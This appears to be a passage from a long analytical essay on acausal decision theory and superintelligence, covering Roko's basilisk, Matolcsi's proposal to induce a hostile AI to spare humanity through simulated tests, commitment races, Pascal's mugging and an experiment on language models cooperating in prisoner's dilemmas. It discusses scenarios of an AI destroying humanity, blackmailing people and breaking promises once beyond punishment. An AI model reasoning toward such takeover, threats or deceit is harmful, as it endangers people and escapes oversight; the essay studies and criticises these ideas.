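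Roko later wrote that the probability of harm to himself was something like 1 in 500. If that figure stands for q × d, and a donor has $20,000 of disposable income, giving it all away is worthwhile only if escaping punishment is worth more than $10 million. His post proposed a cheaper option, which was to buy a lottery ticket. He reasoned that, on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, anyone who buys a ticket wins in some branch of the universe, so a donor who firmly resolved to give away any winnings would have kept their side of the bargain. A $2 ticket is worth buying if escape is worth more than $1,000. When someone asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure". It isn't obvious, though, why a superintelligence that wanted more donations would accept a donation with such a small expected value.

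Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, explains that Roko was arguing against building this superintelligence, although many later readers thought he wanted people to help build it. Roko proposed giving a future AI some other goal that would prevent it from threatening the people who had tried to reduce the risks. Yudkowsky, who deleted the post and banned the topic, denied that an agent that tortured people could count as friendly. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* describes a variant that avoids this objection by dropping the assumption that the superintelligence is benevolent. In this version, the superintelligence has a goal that depends on its own existence, but it still needs a reason to carry out the punishment.

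### Promising to reward a hostile AI

A second version of the argument involves rewards, and the AI is the one that has to guess what someone will do. Matolcsi (2024) traces the idea in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* back at least to a message Rolf Nelson posted to a mailing list in 2007.

Nelson imagined a hostile AI in 2040 whose only goal is to calculate some quantity to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone as a side effect. In 2007, someone publicly promises that if a friendly superintelligence arises instead, they will ask it to make a copy of the hostile AI with the same beliefs and observations. If the copy tries to destroy humanity, they will switch it off before it finishes its calculation. If it rewrites itself to be friendly, they will let it finish. The hostile AI has read the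 whole internet, including this promise, and can't tell whether it is the original or the copy, so it may decide not to destroy humanity. Nelson thought the chance of success was low but not zero. He also suggested promising to ask the friendly superintelligence which promise would have worked best, and then to act as if one had made it.

This suits an AI with a limited goal that it can achieve inside a simulation. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might not count simulated ones. Matolcsi avoids the problem by offering a reward outside the simulation. If humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and spreads across much of the universe, it should run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. When a hostile AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators watch whether it leaves the humans alone, prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI,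 and changes its own code so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does all three, they reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people, or investigates whether it is in a simulation before changing its code, it gets at most a server to run on.

A hostile AI in the real world has to consider that it may be in one of these simulations. If it spares humanity, it loses one planet in the real world or gains ten in a simulation. If it wants as many planets as possible, it should spare humanity when the chance of being in such a simulation is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

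How much would this cost the successful civilisations? Suppose humanity succeeds in a share w of all the worlds that matter, and a hostile AI takes over in the rest. Each successful civilisation runs N simulations and pays ten planets in each. If the AI thinks it is equally likely to be any of the AIs in its position, simulated or real, it should spare humanity when:

10 × N > (1 − w) / w

The left side is the total number of planets that each successful civilisation gives up, and the right side is the odds against success. If humanity succeeds in 20 percent of worlds, each successful civilisation must give up more than four planets, and if it succeeds in 1 percent, more than 99. If only one successful civilisation in a thousand takes part, it must give up about a thousand times as many, which is still very little compared with a large part of the universe.

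People who promise today to take part can't save themselves by keeping the promise, because they will be able to keep it only if no hostile AI takes over their world, in which case they won't need saving. But people in more fortunate worlds could save them by making the same promise and keeping it. Part of their reason for promising is therefore acausal, because their counterparts in other worlds are likely to choose as they do. Another part is causal, because the AI may read what they wrote. Matolcsi published his proposal mainly to give the AI evidence that some people would go through with the plan.

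Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, had already argued against several hopes of this kind. He complained that people who had read about TDT's successors expected agents that follow them to be friendly to one another. One person had suggested that even a paperclip maximiser might leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. Soares answered that people can't fool a superintelligence with simulations run on today's technology, persuade it to give up half the universe in return for less than half, or bargain with resources that it gave them. Matolcsi agreed, but pointed out that the simulators in his proposal would be far more advanced, ask for only one planet, and offer resources they had won in worlds where humanity succeeded.

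In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares raised three objections to plans closer to this one:

- **Success may be extremely rare.** Someone who thinks humanity has a 20 percent chance shouldn't conclude that it succeeds in 20 percent of the quantum branches that start from today. The outcome may already be nearly certain, without anybody knowing which way it will go. If success would take 75 lucky coin flips, w is about 1 in 38 sextillion (3.8 × 10²²), and successful civilisations would struggle to buy even one star for the others.
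- **Hostile AIs may want many different things.** One might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, so the successful humans would have trouble working out whom to trade with and what to offer.
- **The successful may have better uses for their planets.** Soares guessed that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones.

Matolcsi's answer to the second objection is convincing. The simulators can watch the AI and give it planets to use as it likes, so they don't have to guess its goals. On the third, he agreed that the exchange is bad for someone who wants to maximise total welfare. But he thought many people would give up a few planets so that their friends and their friends' children could live in another world, and that these people could make the exchange without anyone else's help.

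The first objection is harder to answer. Matolcsi didn't believe the odds were that bad, and saw no reason to count only the branches that start from today. Many more outcomes are open if the branches start 200 years ago. This probably raises w, but many of the successful civilisations would then have a very different recent history from ours. They would have to care about worlds like ours, and the AI would have to believe that they did. Soares conceded that survivors might use some stars this way, although it looked "pretty dicey" to him.

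The plan could also fail in simpler ways, because the AI might destroy humanity before it considers any of this, or might have a fixed belief that its world is real. Matolcsi didn't claim the plan was a sure defence. He thought the plan could achieve more with an AI that wanted only to survive or to complete a limited task. He would guarantee such an AI's survival if it handed over power to a successor that shared human values. If it merely spared people, it would have a 50 percent chance of surviving, and if it harmed them unnecessarily, it would have at most a 25 percent chance.

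### How good a model would have to be

Roko's version requires a model of a particular person, who may have died long before anyone builds it. RationalWiki's article objects that an accurate model would need an enormous amount of data that will no longer exist, and that recovering it would mean reversing entropy. This seems right for a complete copy of the person's brain, unless they left a very detailed scan. But a predictor may not need a complete copy, and people leave behind messages, photographs, purchase records and years of location data.

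The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* that quantum randomness in the brain wouldn't eliminate Newcomb's problem, because the predictor needs only the probabilities of the person's choices. He also raised, not very seriously, the objection that the predictor couldn't learn the brain's exact state, since quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state.

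For a TDT agent, d is above zero only if the superintelligence's model reproduces some of the reasoning behind the agent's choice. A prediction can be accurate without this, as with the being that predicts one box every time. If a superintelligence knows only that 90 percent of people like the finder keep the wallets they find, it will predict that she keeps hers whatever she does, so d is zero. If its model follows her reasoning well enough to be right 90 percent of the time whichever choice she makes, d is 80 percentage points.

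The need for records also narrows the acausal part of the argument. Someone who leaves enough material for a faithful model will often leave evidence of the act itself. The superintelligence can then look up what she did, so her influence on it is causal. If she leaves very little, no model of her will be very accurate. The acausal link matters most for private acts in well-documented lives, such as returning a wallet that nobody saw her find. Even among these acts, a choice made for a clear reason should be easier to reconstruct than a whim, just as Carlsmith's imperfectly copied AIs would press the same button but draw different doodles.

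The philosopher Preston Greene notes that most philosophers of mind think mental states don't require a biological brain, only a system with similar computational structures and processes. If they are right and the model of the finder is very good, the finder could be that model without knowing it. As in Neal's treatment of Newcomb's problem, even a CDT agent might then return the wallet to benefit the real person.

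The simulated world in Matolcsi's plan only has to convince an AI that has just become able to take over the real world, and it doesn't need to include a copy of any particular person. That is why he insisted that the AI must change its code before it becomes much more intelligent. He expected computer simulations to be good enough. If they weren't, the simulators could set aside real planets, let life evolve there until it built AI, and monitor everything with tiny robots.

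The AI must also think it fairly likely that it is in such a simulation. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* applies the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. If far more minds in the AI's position are inside simulations than outside them, the AI should conclude that it is probably inside one. Soares accepted that it might be in a simulation to some small degree, but saw no particular reason to expect the simulators to reward it for being nice to humans. Matolcsi replied that the AI would ask who could want to simulate Earth at exactly this moment, and that the descendants of people on Earth were an obvious answer. Those descendants might be hostile AIs, but he thought that a civilisation friendly to humans had at least as good a reason to run the simulation. That seems plausible, but it is a guess about the simulators' motives.

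In Roko's version, the superintelligence models a person who can't model it in return. The person's choice can still be linked to its prediction, just as the forecast in Newcomb's problem depends on the reasoning of someone who knows almost nothing about how the predictor works. But that person knows what the predictor does once it has made the forecast, while we don't know what a superintelligence would do with a model of us. We would have to infer that from its motives, and its motive for responding depends on whether we can predict what it will do.

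### Whether it would follow through

By the time a superintelligence exists, the people it might punish have either given their money or kept it. Punishing them would use resources without changing what they gave. In a 2014 comment reproduced by the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to Roko's argument. The same is true of rewards, since rewarding someone in 2060 for returning a wallet in 2026 wouldn't change whether they returned it.

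If the superintelligence follows CDT, this obstacle is decisive. A CDT agent may rewrite itself to keep promises or cooperate with copies, as in Soares and Fallenstein's example, but only to influence predictions that the rewriting can still affect. Suppose the superintelligence can first change its code on 1 January 2040. It then has a reason to become an agent that rewards people who help it, because anyone who studies it after that date will find the new code and may help it as a result. It can't affect what people guessed about it in 2026, so it has no reason to commit itself to rewarding or punishing what they did then.

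However, the superintelligence might never have followed CDT. Its designers could have built in TDT or one of its successors, or it could have learned similar reasoning from what people have written. Agents with such theories might also win out because they do better, though *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* disputes this. It argues that maximising expected utility as an acausal theory calculates it doesn't imply acquiring more resources. In Dai's mixed population, for example, the CDT agents became richer by exploiting everyone else's cooperation.

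Even a superintelligence that follows TDT needs a reason to respond. In a simple version of its own calculation, it should respond if:

r × B > k

Here r is how much more likely people are to help if the superintelligence's computation outputs "respond" than if it outputs "don't respond". B is what their help is worth to the superintelligence, and k is what it gives up by responding. The dying hitchhiker pays because the driver's accuracy makes r very high (98 percentage points) and because being rescued is worth far more than the payment.

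Punishing or rewarding people might take very little of a superintelligence's enormous resources, and a benevolent one would place a high value on arriving a day sooner. Even a small r could therefore be enough to justify doing so, which is why it matters a great deal whether r is small or exactly zero. Someone who fears punishment after reading a forum post is afraid of an agent described in the post. If the real superintelligence's computation had the opposite output, the post would probably have contained the same words, and the reader would have been just as afraid. In that case r is zero, and the superintelligence would gain nothing by carrying out the threat.

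People may be able to reason roughly about what any sensible agent would do, and their guesses may depend slightly on what it would actually do, as the answers of someone who is bad at arithmetic depend on the correct ones. But most LessWrong users who considered Roko's superintelligence concluded that it wouldn't bother to punish anyone, and that expectation gives it little reason to.

Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough about a future AI for it to blackmail them, even if they tried to make themselves vulnerable. He added that the best outcome for the AI would be for people to believe it would punish them, without it having to do so. To rule out a bluff, people would need to know very well how the AI reasons. Two AIs that could read each other's code might manage this, but a person who has only heard an argument about a superintelligence cannot. The same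 problem applies to promised rewards, since the superintelligence could let people expect a reward and then keep its resources.

The hostile AI in Matolcsi's plan has a simpler reason to cooperate. If it is in a simulation, sparing the humans there causes the simulators to reward it, so it can accept the offer even if it follows CDT. The simulators are the ones who might not follow through, since they have already won and giving away planets saves nobody in their own world. Matolcsi relies on them wanting to keep a promise and caring about people elsewhere, and says he would put a lot of his own resources into keeping it. This is a claim about human loyalty more than about decision theory, and people do sometimes keep promises when they would lose nothing by breaking them.

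The hostile AI in the real world would also have to keep its side of the bargain. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that once an AI became a superintelligence, it would have no practical reason to keep its word, because nobody could punish it for breaking it. This is why Matolcsi wants the AI to bind itself early, while it is still unsure whether anyone is watching. The simulators in his proposal would check that it had bound its successors as well. Whether a young AI could reliably bind successors far more intelligent than itself is another open question.

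### Experiments with existing AI systems

Although researchers can't test a superintelligence, they can test how existing AI systems treat agents like themselves. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine large language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, and collected ten answers at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

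| Model | What happened as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0 percent, and began to cooperate every time at some point between 60 and 80 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most at 80 percent similarity, in 70 percent of answers, but never above that level |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected |
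| GPT-4o | Mixed both choices at every level, cooperating slightly more often as the score rose |

Kundu and colleagues also had another AI model check the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Self-interest appeared frequently throughout, and concern for the players' combined welfare was mostly absent. Superrational reasoning like Hofstadter's became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of answers. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason like a CDT agent, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker even at 100 percent similarity.

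Kundu and colleagues modelled this behaviour by assuming that a player who considers switching choices expects the other player to switch too with probability b, and otherwise to keep the same choice. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays each 1, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Starting from mutual defection, a player who switches to cooperation expects 2b, which is better than 1 if b is above one half. Starting from mutual cooperation, a player who switches to defection expects b + 3(1 − b), or 3 − 2b, which is worse than 2 under the same condition. Cooperation is therefore stable when the players are similar enough. If b is zero, the model gives the standard result, in which both defect. The AI systems' choices changed with the payoffs roughly as the model predicts.

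These results show that some AI systems already act on something like an acausal link. Kundu and colleagues cite a related finding from Anthropic's 2026 tests of its model Claude Opus 4.7, in which greater capability was associated with attitudes more favourable to EDT. If that trend continued, a superintelligence would be less likely to start out with CDT. But favouring EDT in answers to questions does not amount to following TDT, and a trend among today's systems may not extend to a system very different from them.

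There are also reasons to doubt that the models were responding to a real link. Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Some models cooperated much less when the researchers described the same score as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players. With only ten answers at each level, a figure such as Claude's 70 percent has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

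The experiments provide very little evidence about how a superintelligence would treat people. They paired AI systems with other AI systems, and cooperation depended on a high similarity score. A superintelligence and a person in 2026 might score very low, and at 0 percent the six models in the first row of the table always defected. Also, neither player in the prisoner's dilemma knows the other's choice when choosing, whereas a superintelligence deciding whether to reward someone could already know what that person had done.

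## Threats, opposite effects and very small probabilities

Even if a superintelligence will one day model people alive now and treat them better or worse because of what it learns, people shouldn't simply do whatever they think it wants. Giving in to threats can attract more of them, and a different superintelligence might want the opposite. The inequality q × d × V > c is also suspicious because it can hold for almost any sacrifice if V is large enough.

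### Refusing threats

In a hypothetical case, a threatener demands $20 and will do $100 of damage if the target refuses. Making the threat costs the threatener $1, and carrying it out costs another $5.

| | Target gives in | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens, and punishes refusal | Threatener gains $19, target loses $20 | Threatener loses $6, target loses $100 |
| Makes no threat | No change | No change |

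Once the threat arrives, giving in saves the target $80. But the threatener predicts the target's response before deciding whether to make the threat. If the target gives in with probability p, the threatener gains 19p − 6(1 − p) dollars on average, or 25p − 6, so the threat is profitable only if p is above 0.24. A threatener who knows that the target always refuses will therefore not make the threat, while a target who always gives in loses $20.

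This works only if the threatener predicts well. Suppose it judges people correctly with probability a and threatens only those it expects to give in. Someone who refuses loses 100(1 − a) on average, from threats made by mistake, and someone who gives in loses 20a. Refusing is better if a is above five sixths (about 83 percent). The required accuracy rises with the size of the punishment. In Schwarz's case, a single $1 payment prevents ruin. If ruin costs $1 million, the threatener would have to be right more than 99.9999 percent of the time for refusing to be better, which may be why FDT's advice to refuse looks so strange there.

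Punishment might also take very little of a superintelligence's resources, and the threat itself takes none, because the superintelligence sends no message to people in the past. If it gains G when someone gives in and uses k to punish someone who refuses, threatening is worthwhile once the probability p of giving in exceeds k/(G + k). If k is a thousandth of G, that is about 0.1 percent. Few people would refuse 99.9 percent of the time. They resist blackmail on some occasions and give in on others, and someone who has sworn to refuse may waver when frightened.

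Even so, as the previous section explained, a superintelligence has no reason to carry out a threat against people who can't tell it from a bluff, however easily they scare. That inability probably protects them better than their willpower does.

### Whether refusing requires TDT

Much of the case for refusing to give in to threats is causal, because giving in can lead to more of them. A child who hands over lunch money may invite more bullying, and a government that pays one ransom encourages the next kidnapper. A CDT agent can refuse for this reason. If it expects threats, it can also bind itself to refuse before anyone predicts what it will do.

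CDT gives no reason to refuse a single unexpected threat when the refusal won't affect any later ones, so a CDT agent in the example above would pay the $20. A TDT agent would refuse, because whether it faces the threat at all depends on a forecast of its output. The same reasoning leads it to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker.

In Alice and Bob's story from the previous section, leaving the money causes Bob to treat Alice better, so a CDT agent in her place pays. Such an agent can therefore fall victim to a threat that only a superintelligence with some other decision theory would carry out. TDT gives Alice a reason to refuse only if Bob's policy depends on what he expects her to do. If he would punish her even knowing that she never gives in, her refusal achieves nothing.

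A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* thought that people should ignore acausal blackmail for the same reason they ignore ordinary blackmail, and that TDT or FDT only makes this a little more formal. That seems right for most purposes. Someone can adopt a rule against giving in to blackmail without any view on Newcomb's problem. TDT is needed to show that keeping the rule is rational even when breaking it would have no bad effects.

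### Telling a threat from an offer

A policy of refusing threats but accepting offers needs a baseline, meaning what the other agent would have done if it weren't trying to influence anyone. Suppose a superintelligence gives donors a life worth 100 and everyone else a life worth 80. Donors get 20 more than non-donors whatever the baseline, but this is a threat to non-donors if the superintelligence would otherwise have given everyone 100, and an offer to donors if it would otherwise have given everyone 80.

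One test for a threat is whether the agent would still impose the worse outcome if it expected nobody to respond. Roko's superintelligence would not, since torturing simulations of dead people uses resources and has no purpose except to get people to respond. A superintelligence that merely keeps its resources for itself would do so anyway, so by this test it isn't making a threat.

Rolf Nelson's promise to copy a hostile AI, and to switch the copy off if it tried to destroy humanity, is harder to classify as a threat or an offer. Nobody would otherwise make a copy in order to switch it off, so the AI might call this a threat and ignore it. But without the promise there would be no copy, so the AI might see the chance to finish its calculation as an offer. Whether an AI that refuses all threats would spare humanity could depend on which baseline it used. Matolcsi's ten planets look more like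 an offer.

According to the Alignment Forum's page on Roko's basilisk, Yudkowsky particularly opposed "utility function inverters", agents that pressure others by threatening to bring about what those others most want to avoid. He thought sane agents should want to destroy inverters but shouldn't threaten them in the same way, because nobody wants a world full of inverters. This rules out one proposed defence, threatening a blackmailing AI with punishment by thousands of other AIs. The person who started the discussion of why the basilisk argument fails also had doubts about that plan, because it would mean creating intelligent observers in order to punish them.

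### Commitment races

An agent that resolves never to give in can face a threatener that has resolved never to back down. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) described how this could lead each side to commit as early as possible. His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. He called them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and cowards because they adapt to threats others have already made.

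In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must swerve or die. If both throw out their wheels at once, both die. The advantage lies in committing first, by which Kokotajlo meant first in the order in which agents learn about each other, which need not match clock time. An agent that thinks hard about its opponent before committing itself may therefore find that it has already lost. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent has a reason to become updateless before it has thought carefully about what those commitments should be.

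His example of a disaster involves two AIs that each modify themselves to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One objects to anybody who demands more than their share under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have obtained. Suppose they have ten stars to divide, and AI A can use all ten but AI B can use at most six.

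| Rule | AI A's share | AI B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5 | 5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.25 | 3.75 |

If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, their claims add up to 11.25 stars. Each thinks the other is a bully, and both have committed to fight.

Yudkowsky's answer was to refuse unfair demands only some of the time. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. If the proposer demands $6 when Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, he accepts with a probability slightly below five sixths. The proposer then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and committing to the demand earlier doesn't help. In the example of the stars, B would accept A's demand for 6.25 with a probability just under 0.8, since 5/6.25 is 0.8. A would gain nothing by demanding more than B thinks fair, and a small disagreement like this one would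 lead to a fight only about a fifth of the time, instead of every time.

It isn't clear that real agents would arrive at such a policy. Kokotajlo argued that even a clever AI might not see the disaster coming in time, because the race rewards agents for committing themselves before they are wise enough to see it. An AI could also bind itself more firmly than a person can, by changing its code. Kokotajlo recalled that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He said he was now glad that he couldn't really commit himself.

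*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. Its author found a potentially fatal flaw within days, and now claims only that the solution may stop a small overlap between commitments from becoming a disaster. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, but isn't convinced by the usual arguments for this.

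Kokotajlo was mainly worried about conflicts between advanced AIs, including the possibility that an AI with our values would get into fights across the multiverse. His account also gives people today some reason not to study possible threateners too closely. Someone who decides to refuse before learning what a particular superintelligence would demand has in effect moved first. But an updateless superintelligence might choose its policy as if it didn't yet know about that decision, and no one has a settled account of which of them would then have moved first.

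### Superintelligences that want the opposite

Someone who considers only one possible superintelligence leaves out the others that might respond to the same act. With several types, a person should make the sacrifice if:

Σ qᵢ × dᵢ × Vᵢ > c

Each type i has its own chance of existing and modelling the person (qᵢ), link to the person's choice (dᵢ) and response (Vᵢ). Vᵢ is negative if that type punishes people who make the sacrifice.

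Suppose a donor is thinking of giving $500 to speed up the development of advanced AI. One type of superintelligence, the "rewarder", would give her something worth $100 million for helping. A rival, the "punisher", would do her $100 million worth of harm because her gift made its own existence less likely. If both are equally probable, their effects cancel:

| Type | q | d | V | Expected value |
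|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarder | 0.0010 | 0.1 | +$100 million | +$10,000 |
| Punisher | 0.0010 | 0.1 | −$100 million | −$10,000 |
| Total | | | | $0 |

The donor should keep her $500. If the rewarder were slightly more likely, with a q of 0.0011, its term would rise to $11,000, the total would be $1,000, and she should donate. But there might also be superintelligences that punish people for giving in to this kind of reasoning, perhaps to discourage blackmail. If these have a q of 0.0002 and the same d and V as the punisher, they subtract $2,000 from the total, and she should keep the money.

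These small differences matter because the stakes are so high. If each response were worth $100 billion, a rewarder that was 10 percent more likely than the punisher would make donating worth $1 million. The donor therefore can't dismiss the calculation just because the terms roughly cancel. She can dismiss it only if they cancel almost exactly, or if she has no more reason to expect a positive total than a negative one.

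Philosophers have long made a similar objection to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should try to believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. Critics answered that different possible gods might reward different beliefs, and some might punish Pascal's. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way. Another commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* applied this objection to superintelligences, since one can imagine many different goals that a future being might punish people for not pursuing.

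The objection is stronger against Pascal because his rewards are infinite. Any positive chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, even if one god is more likely than another, and an infinite reward combined with an infinite punishment has no defined total. With finite stakes, the donor can add up the expected gains and losses, and the total depends on which types are more likely.

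Defenders of the argument have some reason to think the types aren't equally likely. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve if the agent pursuing it exists, so a superintelligence has a reason to encourage help with its creation, while punishing that help would need a special explanation. Someone who can't predict a chess program's moves can still be confident that it would give up a pawn rather than a queen. But that confidence depends on knowing the rules of chess, and a donor doesn't know which superintelligence her money will help. Helping one makes its rivals less likely to exist, and they would also have a reason to encourage their own creation.

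The person who began that discussion suggested another source of asymmetry. Anyone thinking about the argument might already be in a simulation that punishes people who reject it. If the world is as it appears, perhaps only 1 person in 10,000 ever considers such a question, whereas if the universe is full of these simulations, nearly every observer does. Considering the question would therefore raise the odds of the simulations by a factor of 10,000, for example from one in a billion to about 1 in 100,000. That person conceded that the reasoning might be flawed. Even if it is sound, the same factor applies to simulations that punish people who *accept* the argument, so the reasoning doesn't favour either kind.

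It is hard to think of a plausible superintelligence that would punish the finder of the lost wallet for returning it, so the sign of the total may be clearer for everyday decency than for donations. But it is also hard to see why any superintelligence would care much about the wallet, so V is probably far smaller.

### Pascal's mugging

Even if the sum is positive, the reason may only be that it multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous reward or punishment. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In one of his examples, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people.

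The philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote a version as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger points out that if he promises 2,000 times the money, even a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will keep his word makes handing over the wallet a good bet. Pascal thinks such a large repayment is even less likely, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. He eventually promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal gives him the wallet.

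The mugger wins because he can raise the stakes faster than Pascal lowers the probability. A person who reasons this way can lose everything they own to a series of muggers. They may also be unable to compare ordinary acts. Every act has some tiny chance of causing each of an endless series of ever larger consequences, so the sum that gives its expected value may not converge.

Roko's argument differs slightly, because many serious people think a superintelligence is likely to exist. The very small probabilities are that it would model a particular person, that its model would follow that person's reasoning, and that it would respond. Suppose these reduce q × d to 1 in 10²⁰. The finder should then return a $100 wallet only if the response is worth more than $10²² to her, and a defender of the argument can always imagine a punishment long enough to exceed that amount.

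One possible answer is that value has an upper limit. If nothing can be worth more than the equivalent of $10 billion to the finder, a q × d of 1 in 10²⁰ contributes at most a hundred-millionth of a cent. But a limit also means that differences between very large amounts of value matter little. If she cares about everyone and her limit is close to the value of saving a billion lives, she will see little reason to save a trillion instead. Any particular limit is also hard to justify, and a high one still lets muggers demand small sums.

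Another answer is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Someone who ignores any chance below one in a million needn't consider the mugger's threat. But many small risks can add up to a large one. If 1,000 factories each create a 1 in 10 million chance of a disaster, the rule lets each owner ignore the risk from their own factory, although the factories together create a risk of about 1 in 10,000. The rule could also stop people voting in large elections, where one vote may have less than a one in a million chance of deciding the outcome but could bring enormous benefits if it did.

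A third proposal lowers the initial probability of a claim as its stakes rise. The economist Robin Hanson suggested penalizing hypotheses that put someone in an unusual position to affect a vast number of others. If one person can decide the fate of N people, at most about 1 in N of the people involved can be in that position. Giving the hypothesis a probability of about 1/N stops the expected number of lives at stake from growing with N, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

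Yudkowsky objected that this penalty would require people to reject even overwhelming evidence that they could affect so many others. With a penalty of 1 in 10³⁰, evidence that made the hypothesis a trillion trillion times more likely would still leave it with a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Rejecting such evidence would be a serious mistake if humanity is at an early stage of an enormous future. The penalty also does little against a threat to punish one person for a very long time, unless it counts moments of life as well as people.

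Each of these answers has drawbacks, and each affects many choices besides those about superintelligences. But a person doesn't need a complete theory of small probabilities to refuse a mugger. If the mugger makes a threat, the case for refusing threats applies, and giving in will encourage others to try the same thing. That case doesn't cover a promised reward, because accepting a real offer can benefit both sides. To refuse a reward, the person has to rely on its low probability or on some limit to how much it could be worth.

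### Causal effects of the same choice

A choice that might influence a future superintelligence acausally also has causal effects, some of which may reach the far future. For someone who cares about everybody, these effects can easily matter more than any reward from the superintelligence. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, and a $1,000 donation to a safety project reduces its probability by one in a billion. The donation then saves eight lives in expectation. If q × d is 1 in 10,000, a superintelligence's response to the donor would have to be worth 80,000 lives to match that. Counting future generations would raise this figure much further.

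These numbers are only illustrative, and an entirely selfish person would weigh them differently. If she values her own life at $10 million, a one in a billion improvement in her chance of survival is worth one cent, so a large personal reward or punishment would matter more to her. The argument about a future superintelligence therefore appeals mainly to self-interest, except when the response would help other people.

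The distant causal effects of ordinary acts are also very uncertain. Returning a wallet might delay its owner by ten minutes and eventually change who is born a century later. Philosophers call our inability to foresee the overall value of such effects "cluelessness". The usual response is to assume that the unforeseeable good and bad effects cancel out, which resembles the many-gods objection. But returning the wallet also has effects that people can observe, such as the owner getting $100 back and perhaps trusting strangers more. Safety researchers can likewise check whether some of their work succeeds. People can't correct their guesses about the acausal terms in this way, because no one has observed a superintelligence rewarding anybody for a choice.

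### Acausal normalcy

The many-gods objection would be much weaker if most superintelligences and civilisations wanted roughly the same things from everyone. In *Acausal normalcy*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2023) argued that they might, and that their shared norms would look familiar. He thought people had focused too much on frightening deals with one imagined partner. In his view, a civilisation would do better to work out what many others value and produce that, since all of them might respond. It could also help decide which norms the others adopt, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade.

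In the usual story, two civilisations reach an agreement by simulating each other, which leads to simulations inside simulations without end. Critch pointed out that they could instead write down arguments about each other, and that such arguments need not go on forever. He used a result called Payor's lemma. Let x stand for "everyone cooperates" and □ for "it is provable that". Suppose the agents all cooperate if they can prove that a proof of x would lead to x. The proof that they cooperate takes six lines:

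1. x → (□x → x), which is true in ordinary logic whatever x says.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because a proof of x can be extended using line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, which is the agents' rule.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because lines 1 to 4 are a proof of line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Critch thought moral philosophers had long done something roughly similar by asking which norms people would support if everyone reflected on them. He expected respect for boundaries to be among the most widely shared. He used "boundary" to mean something that separates one region from another, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin or a fence, and respecting a boundary means getting consent before crossing it. "Get my consent before entering my home" is therefore a better candidate for a universal norm than "follow this season's fashions". He also mentioned honesty, nonviolence, charity and mercy.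 On this view, acausal reasoning probably supports returning the wallet, if it bears on the finder's choice at all.

This is reassuring, but it gives little reason to think that the shared norms would be familiar to us. A reviewer of Critch's post agreed that abstract reasoning would usually replace simulation and that it helps to think about the acausal economy as a whole. But human moral philosophy may reflect human peculiarities, and other civilisations may have concerns we know nothing about. The reviewer also found little mathematical support for the importance of boundaries and was unconvinced by the use of Payor's lemma, because searching for proofs is impractical and the results are hard to extend beyond simple games.

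Even if the norms are familiar, they may not protect us. A commenter on Critch's post asked why an acausal economy would treat humans well when we can contribute so little to it. Another thought that boundaries exist among people because violators face serious resistance, which a superintelligence may not face from a human. The reviewer added that powerful agents have less to fear from others, and that the way humans treat animals might already have marked us as defectors. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) finds Critch's view useful but unsettled, and compares humanity to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and others not. Critch didn't expect AI systems to discover and obey the norms automatically, so he didn't offer them as a solution to AI safety.

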